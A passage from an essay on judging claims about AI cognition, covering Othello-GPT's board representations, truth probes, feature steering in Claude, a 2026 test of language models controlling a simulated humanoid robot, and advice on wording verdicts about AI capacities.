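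Reliable behavior isn't enough by itself either. Yetman gives the example of a driver who reaches a school from an unfamiliar starting point. She may have used a map or tried every street. To distinguish such explanations in an AI system, an experimenter has to look inside it and change something, as the researchers did with Othello-GPT.

Researchers who examine a model's internal activity can also mistake a correlated cue for the property they are looking for. Levinstein and Herrmann trained probes to tell from a language model's activity whether a statement was true. The probes did well, but when the researchers added negations to the statements, accuracy fell sharply, in some cases to below chance. The probes had apparently found something that usually accompanies truth, much as edge length usually accompanies number on a printed card. An experimenter who had tested only the original statements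 would have mistaken this cue for a representation of truth.

Yetman's conclusion is convincing for Othello-GPT, because without it the model's legal moves in games unlike those it had seen would need another explanation. But meeting the four conditions isn't enough for Adams, who requires non-derived content that can be false. Yetman deliberately doesn't require the possibility of error, because someone can fail by using an accurate map badly. The four conditions may therefore admit too much. The metal strip in an old thermostat bends with the temperature, works the switch and keeps the room comfortable in changing weather. It seems to meet all four conditions, though Adams would say people supply whatever meaning it has.

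The Othello research partly meets Adams's stricter requirements. After the researchers altered a square in the network's activity, it predicted moves that fit the altered board rather than the game it had been given, like the rat that turns toward food the experimenter has moved. However, the researchers had planted this error. A more natural test would use the network's own rare illegal moves, about one in 5,000 in the experiment with missing games. If a probe showed that the network represented the board incorrectly just before such a move, and the move would have been legal on the board as represented, the network would have produced a false representation without the researchers' intervention.

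Some evidence also suggests that the content isn't just the researchers' interpretation. The first team used simple probes to look for squares recorded as black or white and didn't find them. A later team's simple probes did find squares recorded as "mine" or "yours", so the network had organized the board in a way the researchers did not expect. Adams could still object that people invented the game and the notation, and chose to train the network to predict moves. The strength of that objection depends on whether content can become independent of the people who arranged the training.

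Language models also have internal states that fit Yetman's conditions. Researchers found a pattern of activity in Claude 3 Sonnet that corresponded to the Golden Gate Bridge. When they held it at ten times its usual strength, the model brought up the bridge where it otherwise would not have, and described itself as the bridge. The experiment shows that the pattern affects what the model writes, but not whether the pattern stands for a bridge in San Francisco or for a cluster of words about one. Yetman takes no position on that question or on whether language models understand anything.

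Lin distinguishes two meanings of understanding. Functional understanding is roughly the capacity to use information appropriately across different tasks, while human-like understanding also involves a body and experience. Lin thinks current models have a good deal of functional understanding within limited domains but lack human-like understanding. Functional understanding is more useful to an evaluator because tests can show how far a model's appropriate use of information extends and where it fails. Human-like understanding combines several requirements, and a model could meet some without meeting the others. A robot body would meet one, and lasting memory would help with another that Lin mentions, a stable internal state, but neither would show that the model has experiences.

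### A language model in a simulated body

In Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), language models controlled a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. The ten tasks included playing a melody on a toy piano, watering plants and loading a dishwasher. Each model had five practice episodes per task and could keep only the files it wrote, such as notes and code. It then faced ten new scenes per task, with different rooms, lighting and layouts, and started each one fresh with a copy of those files.

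GPT-6.2 Astra did best, succeeding in 61 of 100 episodes, and was perfect on the piano, the abacus and fitting a part onto a cart on a conveyor. Every model could walk the robot to its goal. But across 90 attempts at the dishwasher, only five dishes ended up in the rack, and no model got any laundry into the washing machine.

The robot has no metabolism, so it cannot be cognitive by van Duijn and colleagues' definition, whatever its success rate. Even if we drop that requirement, the 61% figure measures how often the robot finished a task, not whether it coordinated sensing with movement. A toddler who drops every dish is still coordinating the two, whereas a model that has located the piano keys could play the whole melody with a fixed sequence of movements and little further visual input.

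A better test is to take away feedback and see what changes. The Chinese news site 华尔街见闻 (Wallstreetcn) describes such a comparison in RoboColiseum, another simulated test of robot control. Without feedback about how far its movements had missed, the system's success at following instructions fell from 90% to 80%, and the average number of planning decisions rose from 16.7 to 35.6. In another test, with blocks, the full system succeeded in all four layouts, but without a record of its earlier actions it succeeded in only two. In the others, it picked up the block and then kept repeating the same failed attempt to put it down. Four layouts are very few, but the results suggest the system used both its errors and its past actions to decide what to do next.

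It also matters which part of the system makes the corrections. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic's Frontier Red Team reported that language models mostly failed when they had to drive a robot's joints themselves. They did much better when they supervised a pretrained controller, which is software already trained to turn general commands into movements. The model and controller together coordinate sensing and movement at every step, but the model alone does so only when it directs the controller. Someone who credits the language model with sensorimotor coordination should therefore say which movements it corrected itself.

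### How to word a verdict

A claim about an AI system should name the system, the capacity, the conditions and the definition of any disputed term. Lin gives an example of why the system matters. In a 2024 trial, doctors who could use GPT-4 scored two percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning than doctors with ordinary resources, a difference that was not significant. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher. In a later trial, the doctor and the model assessed each case separately before the AI combined their assessments. Doctors then scored 82% to 85%, compared with 75% for those with ordinary resources. The claim that GPT-4 helps doctors diagnose patients therefore had much stronger support when both assessed the case separately first than when doctors were just given access to the model.

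The slime mold raises the same issue. Solé and colleagues describe *Physarum* in a maze as a hybrid, because the solution comes from both the living cell and the walls people built around it. An agent that adds two numbers with a calculator is also a hybrid, made up of a language model and a tool. The agent can add, but we would need to test the language model without the calculator before saying that the model can.

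Naming the capacity and conditions separately from the definition also lets people who disagree about cognition agree on results. *Agentic Cognitive Depth* (2026) does this with five measurements of how agents behave over a series of actions. An enactivist can read them as signs of how closely an agent is coupled to its environment, but evaluators don't have to accept enactivism to use them.

Consider this claim: "GPT-6.2 Astra can control a humanoid robot, so AI now has embodied cognition." A more careful version would be:

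In a November 2026 test, GPT-6.2 Astra controlled a simulated humanoid while running as a coding agent with files saved from five practice episodes per task. It succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes in new scenes, though no model in the test could reliably load a dishwasher. This system is not cognitive by van Duijn, Keijzer and Franken's definition, because it has no metabolism. Without that requirement, it would qualify if it used what it sensed to correct its own movements.

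The original claim generalized from one model to AI, from a simulation to robots, and from success at certain tasks to cognition. A skeptic who says "It only predicts text, so it has no cognition" makes a similar leap, and should also say which definition rules the system out. With the longer version, readers who doubt the 61 successes can repeat the test, and those who think metabolism is irrelevant can dispute the definition.
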